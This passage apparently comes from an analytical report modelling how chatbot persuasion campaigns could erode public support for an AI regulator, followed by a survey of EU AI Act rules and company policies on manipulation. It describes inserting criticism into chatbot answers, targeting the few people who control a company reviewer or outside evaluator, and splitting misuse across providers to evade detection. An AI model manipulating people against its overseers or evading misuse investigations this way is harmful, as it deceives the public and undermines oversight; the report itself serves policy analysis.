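The figure for monthly conversations assumes that each one lowers a person's support by 10 points and that 40% of the accumulated drop remains a month later. A month after the latest conversation, support would be down by 4 + 1.6 + 0.64 + … points, a total that approaches 6.7. That could be too high, because people may tire of hearing the same arguments, or too low, because the part of the effect that survives the first month seems to fade slowly after that.

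Reach makes the greatest difference in the table but is also the hardest to achieve. To reach half of all adults, someone would have to insert criticism of the regulator into answers on unrelated subjects in nearly every popular chatbot. ChatGPT, which 44% of adults use, is the only one that could come close on its own. Among so many users, somebody would probably notice and publish the evidence, and the company might then lose more support than the regulator.

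Even the largest result, 1.96 points, is less than a third of the 7-point drop in Democrats' diffuse support for the Supreme Court around the *Dobbs* ruling. An AI regulator could therefore lose more public support from an unpopular decision than from a large chatbot campaign. A campaign that followed such a decision might have a larger effect than those in the table, because people would already be angry.

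The calculation is of little use for overseers who don't depend directly on the public. To remove a company reviewer, an attacker may need to convince only one manager. A campaign against an outside evaluator could target a few hundred officials, journalists and executives without changing average public opinion.

### Rules on manipulation

The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter on safety and security requires signatories to assess their most advanced models for four risks, including "harmful manipulation". The code defines this as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025.

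The AI Act prohibits AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover a chatbot that invented evidence of corruption against a regulator, but probably not one that gave 20 accurate but one-sided facts. Experiments suggest the second would be at least as persuasive. The Act also requires companies to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious.

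AI developers' own rules on persuasion differ. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, saying it would rely instead on rules for its models' behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangerous abilities it monitors under its Frontier Safety Framework.

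A campaign that builds its own chatbot can ignore such policies. A company's investigators can also fail to detect misuse of its products when the user splits the work among models from several providers. The operator in the February case did this, and no single company could see everything the agent was doing.
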